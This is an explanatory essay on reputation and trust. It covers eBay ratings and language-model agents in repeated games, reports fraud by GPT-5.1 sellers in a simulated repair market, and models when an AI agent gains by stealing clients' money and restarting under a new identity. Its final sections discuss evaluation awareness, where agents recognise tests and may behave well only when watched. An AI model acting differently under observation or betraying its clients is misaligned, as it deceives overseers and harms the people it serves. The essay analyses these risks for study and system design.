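Ratings can improve a market by selection, if bad sellers lose business and leave, or by discipline, if sellers who would otherwise cheat behave well to protect their scores. The difference matters most when a seller is about to close down, because discipline may stop working once the seller has less need of a good score.

Most of the evidence fits both explanations. Buyers would pay more to a seller with a long record whether they thought the seller was honest by nature or had a lot to lose. Cabral and Hortaçsu found that sellers received more negative ratings just before they left eBay than they had on average over their careers. Some may have planned to leave and stopped making an effort, as a normal borrower does in the last round of the lending game. But others may have left because of bad ratings, and Cabral and Hortaçsu also found that sellers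 with worse reputations were more likely to leave.

The end of retaliation in May 2008 offers a better test, because buyers could suddenly complain more freely about sellers who were already in business. Klein and colleagues followed about 15,000 eBay users from July 2006 to July 2009. They measured buyers' satisfaction by the untraceable star ratings, whose rules did not change in 2008. Satisfaction rose significantly after the change, but sellers did not leave at a higher rate. Klein and colleagues concluded that the change mainly disciplined sellers. Even badly rated sellers apparently found it more worthwhile to treat buyers better than to leave.

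The rise in average star ratings is unlikely to come from a change in who left ratings. Buyers could give stars only along with an ordinary rating, so fear of retaliation may have kept some unhappy buyers from leaving either. If these buyers began rating sellers in 2008, the averages should have fallen. Klein and colleagues also found that the number of ratings did not change much.

Sellers with worse ratings before the change improved but still did worse than the others afterwards, so their ratings continued to reveal something about the sellers themselves as well as their incentives.

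Selection may also have played a larger part than the exit rate suggests. When bad sellers lose customers to better ones, the average purchase improves even if no seller leaves or tries harder. Tracking each seller's own ratings does not capture this shift. Saeedi also found that the overall quality of the marketplace improved once sellers could no longer retaliate, but either selection or greater effort by sellers could produce that result.

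Klein and colleagues sampled people who were already selling on eBay in May 2007, with large sellers overrepresented. They had no data on new sellers, so they could not tell whether the change discouraged dishonest people from starting to sell there.

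## Whether language models build and use reputations

A language model generates text in response to a prompt, the text it is given. Experimenters make a model play a game by putting the rules, payoffs and history so far into the prompt and treating the reply as a move. Researchers call a model that acts this way an agent.

An agent uses reputations if it treats others according to their records. It builds a reputation if it behaves better when others will see its own record. An agent could easily do one without the other, just as a buyer who avoids badly rated sellers might still be dishonest when selling.

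People in laboratory games usually take home the money they earn. A language model agent receives only points and, in most of these experiments, an instruction to maximise them. The prospect of losing points later can therefore influence it only if it follows that instruction and takes later rounds into account.

Researchers have studied such games since at least 2023, when the first version of *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) appeared. Much of the early work used models that are now old. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) uses a donor game, in which one agent decides whether to give something up so that another gains. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) uses a version in which no two agents meet more than once, so a self-interested agent has a reason to give only if giving will make others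 treat it better.

In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, the top half of the agents survived each generation and gave advice to newcomers. According to the summary in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), cooperation rose over ten generations among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o and did not reliably rise among those built on Gemini 1.5. Each population used only one model. The design also could not rule out that newcomers' strategies drifted in one direction regardless of which agents survived.

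*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) reports that agents avoid a collapse in cooperation by forming reputations of one another and choosing their connections accordingly. But the agents do this because the designers prompt them to. The result is evidence that a reputation system can help, but it is little evidence of whether agents would take reputations into account without one.

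### One round with a new partner

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, alongside the older GPT-4o and a smaller Qwen model. These are among the most recent models in this literature, though all date from 2025 or earlier.

One of the games was a prisoners' dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points and mutual defection gives each 1. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets 0. Agents played it once, repeatedly with the same partner, or repeatedly with a randomly chosen partner each round. When partners changed, an agent could see what its current partner had done in the last three rounds.

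The experimenters called the actions A0 and A1 and asked each agent to maximise its total points. They told agents with changing partners that future partners would see their actions, and that each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another.

Suppose an agent meets a partner that cooperated in all three visible rounds. The agent replies with a percentage for each action, such as 100 for A0 and 0 for A1, and a program draws the action from those percentages. The partner chooses at the same time. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If only the agent defects, it gets 3, but its next three partners will see the defection. If all three then defect, the agent can expect to lose at least 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 1.95 points, after gaining 1. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if later partners punish defectors, but not if they ignore the record.

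The experimenters also used a trust game in which both players move at once. The average payoffs were:

| | Prisoners' dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|
| If everyone defected | 1 | 4 |
| Single round | 1.10 | 4.56 |
| Same partner | 1.77 | 9.31 |
| Changing partners, partner's record visible | 1.41 | 8.00 |
| Changing partners, with the records of their earlier partners too | 1.36 | 6.55 |
| If everyone cooperated | 2 | 10 |

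In this prisoners' dilemma, each act of cooperation adds one point to the pair's total, so the averages imply that agents cooperated about 10% of the time in a single round, 77% with the same partner and 41% with changing partners. Cooperation was slightly lower when agents had the records of a partner's earlier partners, even though those records should help an agent tell an unprovoked defection from a punishment.

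Visible records helped much less in the other two games. In a public goods game, where three players decide whether to contribute to a shared pot, the average payoff was 1.09 with changing partners and 1.02 in a single round, on a scale from 1 to 1.5. In the traveller's dilemma, where each player gains by naming a slightly lower number than the other, payoffs did not improve.

Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination only three times, so they rely on totals across more than 50,000 decisions. They also had no condition in which partners changed and records were hidden. The difference between 10% and 41% could come from the records, from the prospect of more rounds, or from the prompt's statement that an agent's actions might influence future partners.

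### How agents treat others' records

When partners changed, Tewolde and colleagues found that agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. If agents had updated their beliefs about type in the usual way, they should have considered a partner that had cooperated more reliable than an unknown one. However, partners lacked a history only in the first round, so agents may have cooperated less later because they had since met defectors.

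Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, isolated how models respond to a partner's record by using single-round games with strangers. They tested five small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to larger ones. In 1,000 trials, they showed an agent its partner's recent moves and a score from −5 to 5 that added 1 for each cooperation and subtracted 1 for each defection.

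The three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, cooperated 53 percentage points more with high-scoring partners than with low-scoring ones. For the two ordinary instruction-tuned models, the difference was 37 points.

These agents responded to the record, but not in the way that would earn the most points. Defecting earned 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A player who cared only about points would therefore defect against everyone and gain most by defecting against partners with good records. The agents seem to have followed something more like a norm of rewarding good conduct.

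The models were less consistent when they had to judge a partner from experience. Jung, Oh and colleagues also had each model play 50 matches of 30 rounds against each of four fixed strategies. The two "generous" strategies always cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation and sometimes forgave a defection. The two "extortionate" ones started by defecting and never cooperated right after the model had defected. Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 points more with the generous strategies than with the extortionate ones, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 33 points more. Olmo-3-7B-Think cooperated about equally with both kinds, and Llama-3.1-8B cooperated 12 points more with the extortionate ones.

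A more capable model also failed to punish bad conduct in a market much like car repair. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had four GPT-5.1 sellers and four GPT-5.1 buyers trade for 16 rounds. Each buyer has a big or a small problem and cannot tell which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while a thorough one costs 6 and solves both. Sellers first set a price for each treatment, but can then charge the higher price for the cheap one.

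In one condition, sellers kept the same labels throughout, so each buyer could recognise those it had dealt with. In the other, the experimenters shuffled the labels every round. Each condition had 15 markets. A buyer whose problem remained unsolved could be certain that the seller had given the cheap treatment for a big problem, because the thorough treatment always works.

With permanent labels, buyers could have avoided sellers that had cheated them, but they kept buying as long as prices were low enough. When the experimenters told sellers to maximise their own payoff, buyers earned a total of $55 with permanent labels and $160 with shuffled ones. They could have earned about $102 by staying out of the market.

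### When an agent's own conduct goes on record

In half of the trials with scores, Jung, Oh and colleagues told the agent that its choice would change its own public score and that future opponents would see it. In the other half, they said the choice was anonymous. The reasoning models cooperated about 12 percentage points more when told their choice would affect their public score. The instruction-tuned models cooperated only 4 points more, and at some scores they cooperated less.

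No later opponent saw these choices. An agent that believed the announcement may still have been protecting its future score, or it may have associated being observed with cooperating, without considering how a better score would help it.

Varying the expected number of rounds can help distinguish these explanations. Tewolde and colleagues did this in the prisoners' dilemma with changing partners and visible records. The average payoffs imply that agents cooperated about 54% of the time when the chance of another round was 70%, 41% when it was 80%, and 32% when it was 90%. An agent that expects more rounds has more to lose from a bad record, so it should cooperate more. Longer games give cooperation more time to break down, which might explain part of the fall, but the result is hard to reconcile with agents that carefully weigh later rounds.

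The agents also missed the best opportunity to build a good record. In the first round with changing partners, all the models except the Gemini ones free-rode in the public goods game or undercut their partners in the traveller's dilemma 50% to 100% of the time.

Erlei and Meub's comparison of permanent and shuffled labels is closer to what a seller would face in a real market. Sellers that had to maximise their own payoff almost always chose the cheap treatment for big problems, whether or not buyers could recognise the seller. Sellers without a stated objective did this about 6 percentage points less often with permanent labels than with shuffled ones, and overcharged about 2 points less often, but most of their behaviour was still dishonest.

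This small improvement did not hold for every kind of seller. Sellers told to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer gave the thorough treatment for small problems about 22 percentage points more often when labels were permanent than when they were shuffled. With sellers that had no stated objective, buyers earned $184 when labels were permanent and $103 when they were shuffled, whereas buyers dealing with self-interested sellers earned less when labels were permanent.

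### Whether a known end matters

The sellers and buyers knew that there would be 16 rounds. Erlei and Meub point out that self-interested sellers who reason backward from the last round would then always commit fraud, as in Selten's chain-store argument. They observed nearly constant fraud, but a seller that ignored later rounds would behave the same way.

The sellers without a stated objective provide slightly better evidence. When they had permanent labels, their probability of giving the cheap treatment for big problems rose by about 0.4 percentage points per round. The direction fits the theory, but the total rise was only about 5 points over the whole game.

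*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares games with a known last round to games with a stated probability of continuing. A model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the end was uncertain, by 1.8 to 3.3 tokens, the experiment's unit of cooperation. But when the last round was known, the model did not defect in it. It apparently responded to the general description of the game without working out what the last round meant for its own choice. Smaller models behaved the same in both conditions. According to the paper, other researchers have found last-round defection in frontier models, so this failure may be limited to models smaller than those.

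An older OpenAI model was also fairly insensitive to the expected length of a match. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) examines tournaments that varied the chance of another round. In a sample of the model's written explanations, it defected 69 times after considering how long the match might last, but only 7 of those defections came as the expected future got shorter. It much more often considered the length and cooperated anyway.

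Experimenters can test backward reasoning only if they tell the agents when the game ends. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), agents played 15 rounds of a prisoners' dilemma and cooperated 89% to 95% of the time through the last round. The first version of the paper treated this as a departure from backward reasoning. The second version corrects that interpretation, because the agents saw the current round number but did not know the total.

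### Textbook strategies, prompt wording and missing stakes

An agent may cooperate because it has learned from its training text how people are supposed to play well-known games. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that this helped their models in the prisoners' dilemma. Calling the actions A0 and A1 hides the familiar words, but a model can still recognise the payoffs. The poor results in the traveller's dilemma fit this explanation. The trust game results fit it less well. Tewolde and colleagues believe nobody had tested AI agents on their simultaneous version of that game before, yet average payoffs came closer to full cooperation than in the more famous prisoners' dilemma.

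The wording of the prompt can also change a model's behaviour when the payoffs stay the same. Jung, Oh and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt for the 30-round matches, a reminder that the best choice for a single round may not give the highest total. The gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation with generous and extortionate strategies rose from 53 to 80 percentage points, while Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed.

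Qwen's written reasoning suggests why the sentence helped. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns an average of 3*p* in the current round and defecting earns 4*p* + 1, which is always more. The model made this calculation and defected, ignoring how its choice would affect the partner's later moves. Jung, Oh and colleagues conclude that it could play for the long run but needed a reminder.

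Telling agents that they have an audience can change their behaviour even when no payoffs are at stake. In the 100 debates reported in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026), agents used a more varied vocabulary when told that university researchers were monitoring them than when told that nobody was. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) also argues that agents in debates may respond to the audience and reputational pressures described in the prompt. If agents cooperate more after being told that a choice will be public, that is therefore weak evidence that they care about later payoffs. Erlei and Meub's permanent and shuffled labels are less open to this objection, because they change whom buyers can actually recognise.

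In experiments with real later rounds, such as those by Tewolde and colleagues and by Erlei and Meub, bad conduct could lose an agent points later, so a lack of later consequences can't explain it. Agents may still have behaved badly because they gave those points little weight. In Erlei and Meub's market, buyers also rarely punished bad conduct, so sellers may have lost little by it, and even a seller that cared about later rounds would have had limited reason to be honest.

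The agents' explanations are not enough to show whether they build and use reputations. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify these explanations and found frequent references to trust and to influencing others' later behaviour when agents played repeatedly. But *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) cites research showing that a model's written reasoning does not reliably explain its choices. This also weakens an earlier finding by Xie and colleagues, who relied partly on such reasoning to interpret the amounts sent in single and repeated trust games and concluded that language models generally show trust.

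A cleaner experiment would give every agent the same prompt, with no hint about the value of a good record, and vary only whether later partners respond to past conduct. Agents that act on reputational incentives should learn to behave better where partners reward it, and should stop doing so as the known end of the game approaches.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) warns that a reputation penalty that would deter a perfectly rational seller may not deter a language model whose behaviour depends on its prompt.

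## Reputation when an AI agent can replace its identity

In most of the games so far, a player that misbehaved had to keep its name. Online, it can often register a new one, as an eBay seller with bad ratings could. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked how much cooperation survives when new names are free. They found that most of it does, but that sustaining it leaves newcomers worse off.

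In the model, many players meet in random pairs each round and play a prisoners' dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator gets −1. After each round, a fixed share of the players leave for good and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but nobody can tell a true newcomer from an old player with a new name.

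If names were permanent, a simple rule would keep everyone cooperating. Players would cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the previous round, and defect against anyone who broke it. The rule fails if players can change names freely, because a player can defect, gain 1 in payoff, and return in the next round as a newcomer with whom everyone cooperates.

### What newcomers pay

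If an agent can replace its identity, a new name has to be worth less than an old one with a clean record, or the agent could cheat and start again without losing anything. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, called "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect on them.

Suppose one player in ten leaves after each round. Established players then have to defect against newcomers about 58% of the time to deter players from defecting and changing names. At that rate, an established player expects a payoff of about 1.06 per round, while a newcomer expects about −0.05 in the first round. A player who defects and changes names gains 1 now and loses 1.11 in the next round. The player has a 90% chance of still being in the game then, so the expected loss just cancels the gain.

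Honest newcomers lose as much at the start as cheats who return under new names. Over an average stay, they get a total of about 9.5, compared with 10 if names were permanent. They recover about half of their initial loss by later defecting on newcomers themselves, so those who leave early lose most. A player who stays for one round gets −0.05 instead of 1. If a quarter of the players left after every round, the average loss would rise from 5% to 14%.

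Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than requiring dues from every newcomer. Established players must expect enough more than newcomers to make a change of name unattractive. Letting them take from newcomers creates that difference with the least total loss, because they gain part of what the newcomers lose. If everyone instead cooperated until the first defection and then defected forever, a single mistake or one malicious player would end all cooperation. If newcomers owed dues only in rounds that follow a defection, they would still owe them in almost every round, because somebody in a large group nearly always defects by accident.

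Dues can take many forms. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic online, the trader without an established reputation had to send a card first and hope the other would send one back.

A fee for each new name could replace the dues and let players trust newcomers at once, but it has to be high enough to deter the richest cheats. If money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones, the fee in this example would have to be at least 111 to outweigh a rich player's gain from defecting. A poor player, who can expect only about 10 from the whole game, would never join.

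Friedman and Resnick preferred to have an intermediary certify one name per person in each community. A cryptographic signature lets the intermediary do this without learning which name the person uses. Participants stay anonymous but can't return under a second certified name, and others are suspicious of anyone without a certified name. This works for people because each person can get only one certified name. One company can run thousands of software agents, so the certified name would presumably have to belong to the company.

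### A public register of agents

Software agents can now sell services to one another and pay automatically, often without either side knowing who owns the other. In August 2025, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a standard way to look up an unknown agent before hiring it. It uses a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and has three registries:

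- The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a description of the agent's services and how to reach it.
- The reputation registry records feedback from clients.
- The validation registry records independent checks of an agent's work. For example, a checker who has put up money as a guarantee might run the job again.

In the original proposal, an agent that accepted a task also authorised the client to leave feedback. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, includes this authorisation and requires scores between 0 and 100. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the version in use is looser. Anyone except the agent's owner and authorised operators can leave feedback, even without having hired the agent, and can enter almost any number. Proof of payment is optional. Reviewers can withdraw their feedback but can't erase it.

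The ban on rating one's own agent does little, because an owner can open another account and rate the agent from there. De Rossi and colleagues also left users to check whether an agent belongs to the web domain it lists. According to the later draft, the system cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

An agent's record may be accurate but describe an earlier version of the agent. In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that an agent's registered identity does not include the language model it runs on, even though a different model can make it behave very differently. An owner could therefore change the model and keep the record. The later draft also lets owners transfer an agent's identity, so its reputation can pass to a new owner, like a firm's name.

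### The register in use

Xiong and colleagues collected the identity and feedback records on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback entries | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Accounts that left feedback | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
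| Share of those accounts flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback after removing flagged accounts | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

One person can use many accounts to praise their own agent or attack a competitor's. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Xiong and colleagues flagged accounts whose behaviour suggested such an attack. Some may have been flagged wrongly, but on two of the three blockchains, most rated agents have feedback only from flagged accounts.

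The top 1% of accounts hold 58.5% of the agents registered on Ethereum, but ownership is less informative because some large holders are platforms that register agents for others. On Base, an account associated with the platform Nookplot transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to separate addresses.

Honest feedback would be hard to interpret too. Some reviewers entered an agent's revenue instead of a rating. Among entries on Ethereum labelled "review", some use a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100, so a 4 could be excellent or terrible. A single entry can also ruin an average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 entries with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that mean to zero. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two.

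The standard's designers expected clients to choose which reviewers to count rather than rely on a plain average, and expected services that rate reviewers to help them choose. Xiong and colleagues found that no such services existed yet. They also found no confirmed deployment of the validation registry on the three main networks. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) describes that registry as "not yet meaningfully populated".

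False identities make it easier to replace an identity. Friedman and Resnick assumed that the public record was true, so a returning cheat had to accept poor treatment from real partners before being trusted under a new name. An owner who uses false identities to write the new agent's first hundred good reviews may be able to skip that stage. Clients then have reason to be even more suspicious of newcomers, including honest ones.

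### When stealing pays more than a good reputation

Even if nobody could fake a record, an agent might gain more by destroying its reputation than by keeping it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that handles its clients' money. In each period, it can serve them honestly for a fee or take the money and start again with a poor record, typically under a new name.

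They describe the agent's reputation by its level and its maturity, both between 0 and 1. The level is how well clients have rated it, and the maturity is how much evidence supports that rating, with recent evidence counting for more. For an eBay seller, the level would be the score and the maturity would reflect the length of the track record. Together they determine how much business the agent attracts. In Gatta and colleagues' numerical examples, business is

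*v* = √(level × maturity)

so a perfect score brings in little business if hardly any evidence supports it.

An honest agent earns a fee *f* on each dollar of business and chooses how much effort to put in. Effort costs money now but improves the agent's level later. If the agent betrays its clients, it takes a share θ of the business, where θ is larger than *f*. It then pays a fixed cost to restart and earns only what its poor new record brings in.

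The trade-off is easiest to see if reputations change so slowly that we can treat them as fixed. The following example uses Gatta and colleagues' basic figures, scaled so that a perfect record attracts $1,000 of business per period. The fee is 6%, a dishonest agent can steal 70%, restarting costs $50, and a new identity attracts $10 of business. The discount factor is 0.9. Both agents in the table have the same level, but one has a much longer record:

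| | Short record | Long record |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Maturity | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Business per period | $200 | $800 |
| Value of staying honest | $120 | $480 |
| Amount it could steal now | $140 | $560 |
| Total value of betrayal, after restarting | $95 | $515 |

The longer record quadruples both the value of honest service and the amount the agent could steal. But the cost of restarting stays at $50, which deters the smaller agent but not the larger one. An agent gains by betraying its clients once it has more than about $446 of business. In this example, clients who choose the agent with the longer record because it seems safer would be choosing the one that gains by stealing from them.

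Whether a better reputation makes betrayal more tempting depends on how much the agent values future fees. For each dollar of business, it can steal 70 cents now or keep earning fees worth *f*/(1 − δ), where *f* is the fee per period and δ is the discount factor. When δ is 0.9, those fees are worth 60 cents, so temptation grows with reputation. When δ is 0.95, they are worth $1.20, and the agent with $800 of business would give up $960 in fees to get about $521 from betrayal.

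A patient agent with a poor reputation may still cheat if restarting is free. At a discount factor of 0.95, the agent with $200 of business would get about $273 by stealing from its present clients and then from those of each new identity, compared with $240 from honest service. If restarting cost $50, stealing would be worth about $101. So a restart cost can keep small agents honest even when, as in the table, it is too low to deter a large one.

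Gatta and colleagues also consider an agent that keeps its name after a betrayal. Complaints lower its level, but it may keep the benefit of a long history, which makes betrayal more attractive than if the agent had to start from nothing. A system therefore gives stronger protection if it ties misconduct firmly to the old identity and makes that identity worthless. An agent that could choose would presumably keep its old name if that name was still worth more than a new one.

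These results depend on two simplifications. The first is that reputation stays fixed. Gatta and colleagues' full numerical solution almost matches this case when reputations change slowly, but when they change faster, a better reputation can increase temptation in some situations and reduce it in others. The second, more serious simplification is that clients respond only to the record, so they keep sending business to an agent that is about to steal it. The lenders in Camerer and Weigelt's game would have worked out what the borrower stood to gain. Clients who knew the figures in the table would want to keep the agent's business below $446.

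### What a deposit changes

Another way to deter betrayal is to make the agent put down a deposit that it forfeits if it cheats. If the deposit is 10% of its business, the agent with $800 of business has to tie up $80. If it could otherwise have invested that money at 3% per period, the deposit costs it $2.40 per period, or 5% of its fees. The deposit reduces the value of honest service from $480 to $456 and the value of betrayal from $515 to $435, so the agent stays honest.

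An agent that never intended to steal pays this cost too. It also has less reason to improve its service, because the extra business from a better reputation is less profitable. Gatta and colleagues prove that, among agents that always stay honest, a larger deposit never increases effort and may reduce it. They therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents betrayal, which for this agent is about $50.

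A larger deposit can make betrayal more tempting for some agents if tying up money is expensive enough. In the fixed-reputation case, a larger deposit never makes betrayal the better choice for an agent that would otherwise have stayed honest, as long as the deposit costs less than the fees it allows the agent to earn. Gatta and colleagues leave open what happens when the deposit costs more than those fees.

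A deposit is easier on newcomers than a fixed entry fee. It grows with the business, so a new agent with $10 of business needs to put down only $1, and an honest agent eventually gets its money back. But somebody has to decide whether a betrayal has occurred. Friedman and Resnick preferred entry fees for this reason, since they thought people on the internet often distrusted central authorities. De Rossi and colleagues left the rules on forfeiture to the separate services that would validate agents' work.

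### Who loses when an agent loses its reputation

Gatta and colleagues treat "the agent or the entity controlling it" as a single decision-maker. That suits a human seller who both does the work and keeps the money, but an AI agent usually involves a language model that chooses the actions, an operator who runs the agent, and a developer who trained the model. Neither the model in *Tempting the Agent* nor the data on ERC-8004 separates these three, so the following account of their incentives is inferred from who receives the money.

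When an agent's reputation is ruined, its operator bears most of the loss. Under ERC-8004, an agent's earnings go to its owner's address unless the owner chooses another, so the owner loses future fees and any deposit. The calculations above therefore apply to an operator deciding whether to have the agent steal. But an operator with many agents loses only that agent's reputation, unless clients know that the same person owns the others.

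The language model doesn't own or earn anything. It may protect the agent's record if its training or instructions lead it to pursue later earnings, but models with such instructions did so inconsistently in the experiments described earlier. Without that aim, the prospect of lost business has no obvious way to influence what the model does next.

A reputation can still improve the agent's conduct by giving the operator a reason to supervise it. Suppose the model has a 1% chance each period of misdirecting the clients' money on its own, without any gain to the operator. With $800 of business and no deposit, the operator would pay just over $4 of its $48 in fees per period for a check that prevented this. An operator that could restart under a good name for free would not pay anything for the check.

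The developer has less at stake in any one agent. Many operators may use the same model, and clients who see an agent fail may not know which model it runs on or whether the operator's instructions caused the failure. Developers would have more to lose if clients could trace repeated failures to a particular model.

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose to link every agent to a responsible human through a public chain of ownership, so that rewards and sanctions reach that person. They argue that owners will then make their agents behave well, and that the agents as a group will behave well if most owners are reasonable. An owner could no longer escape a bad record by retiring the agent. But somebody would have to verify who the owners are, as Friedman and Resnick's intermediary does. The argument also depends on owners being able to control their agents, which a fear of sanctions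 does not guarantee.

Clients can still learn from an agent's record when nobody with control over the agent has anything to lose, just as buyers learned about the supplier that delivered at random, as long as the agent's model, instructions and tools stay the same. They can also stop hiring the agent if it does badly. Making the record public would not lead such an agent to behave better. The agent would also have no reason to behave worse on its last job, unlike a borrower who repays only to get the next loan.

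## How to read an AI agent's track record

An AI agent's behavior depends on its model, instructions and tools, which together make up its type. A good record is evidence of a good type only to the extent that a worse agent would probably have produced a different record.

Suppose a client thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent cuts corners, and then learns that it has completed 100 tasks without a visible error. For simplicity, assume that a careful agent never makes one. How much the record should reassure the client depends on when an agent that cuts corners would have been likely to err:

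| How an agent that cuts corners behaves | Chance that it completes the 100 tasks without a visible error | Client's belief afterwards that the agent cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Errs visibly in 5% of tasks | 0.6% | 0.07% |
| Errs in 5% of tasks, but checks catch only one error in five | 37% | 3.9% |
| Errs in 5% of tasks unless it recognises a test, as it did in 90 of the 100 | 60% | 6.2% |
| Errs only in high-stakes tasks, in 5% of them, and one of the 100 was high-stakes | 95% | 9.5% |
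| Never errs when it recognises a test, and recognised all 100 | 100% | 10% |

The score is 100% in every row. To find out which row applies, the client needs to know what the tasks were, how the results were checked and whether the agent could tell it was being tested.

In the fourth row, the belief would fall below 1% only after 47 high-stakes tasks without an error, and no number of low-stakes tasks could replace them. If careful agents also err in 1% of tasks, the clean record in the first row lowers the belief to 0.18% instead of 0.07%, because even a careful agent would have needed some luck to produce it.

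### Tests that an agent can recognise

Much of what clients know about a new agent comes from tests that its developer or an outside evaluator ran before release. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise such tests evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use and asked them which were which. Given one of each, the models would in effect have picked out the test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. In each of the three commercial model families tested, the newest model did best.

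Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked, not whether models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. Evidence on whether they act on it is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which altering models' awareness of being tested changed safety-relevant conduct, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. A 2026 study edited models' written reasoning to add or remove statements that they were in a test, and found at most small effects on their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are abilities that vary independently.

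An agent that can recognise tests may behave the same way in them as in other work, but a client who is unsure of this can learn only a limited amount from tests. Suppose the agent recognised all 100 of its tests and made no errors. The client thinks that half of the agents that cut corners never do so in a test they recognise, while the other half err in 5% of all tasks, including tests. The results then lower the client's estimate of the probability that the agent cuts corners from 10% to about 5.3%. A million more error-free tests would leave it at about 5.3%, because they can rule out only the agents that err even in tests they recognise.

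An agent that recognises a test may also behave worse than it would in ordinary use. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it has worked out that its actions have no consequences there. A bad result in a recognisable test is therefore ambiguous too.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (how well its aims match those intended) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Li and colleagues recommend the less drastic step of publishing test results together with how easily models recognise the test.

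Records of real work reduce this problem but do not remove it. An agent that is careful whenever it expects a check may also be careful in real jobs it expects the client to inspect. Clients learn most from jobs they inspect afterwards without having given the agent any sign that they would.

### How much 300 clean tasks can show

Even if agents never recognised tests, a clean record would support only a limited claim. An agent that fails in 1% of tasks has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 independent tasks without a failure, and one that fails more often has a smaller chance. So 300 tasks without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the failure rate.

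This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean tasks. A bound of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean tasks, and one in ten thousand takes about 30,000. If the agent has failed once, a bound of 1% requires about 470 tasks instead of 300.

The agent may be much better than the bound, but the record cannot show that it is. For many jobs this doesn't matter. But a client who could lose 999 times as much from a failure as they would gain from a success should rely on the agent only if its failure rate is below one in a thousand. A record of 300 clean tasks is far too short to establish that.

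Other industries face the same difficulty. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To show from experience alone that it meets this target, an aircraft type would have to fly about three billion hours without such an error.

By making failures more likely, engineers can more quickly find weaknesses that ordinary tasks would rarely reveal. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest testing agents with corrupted memories, failing tools and misleading content. Clients should not expect the same failure rate in normal use.

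The calculation also requires the tasks to be independent and to resemble future ones. If the 300 tasks are 30 jobs that the agent did ten times each, and each job always turns out the same way, the client has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound rises to about 9.5%. Real agents' results do vary between attempts, so repeating a job adds some information, but less than a new job would.

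Lists of failures are hard to interpret without the number of tasks attempted, which reports often omit. Ten reported incidents would be alarming in 1,000 tasks and impressive in a million. Pan and colleagues contrast this with self-driving cars in California, where companies report both how often a test car left autonomous mode and how many miles it drove. For agents, they suggest counting hours worked or calls to software tools instead of miles.

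### Why copies of a model are poor witnesses for each other

A developer can run thousands of copies of an agent. If the copies all have the same model, instructions and tools, clients can pool the copies' records. A hundred copies that have each completed three different tasks provide about as much evidence as one copy that has completed 300. But the copies also share any weakness that no task has yet exposed, so if a client divides important work among them, they may all fail together.

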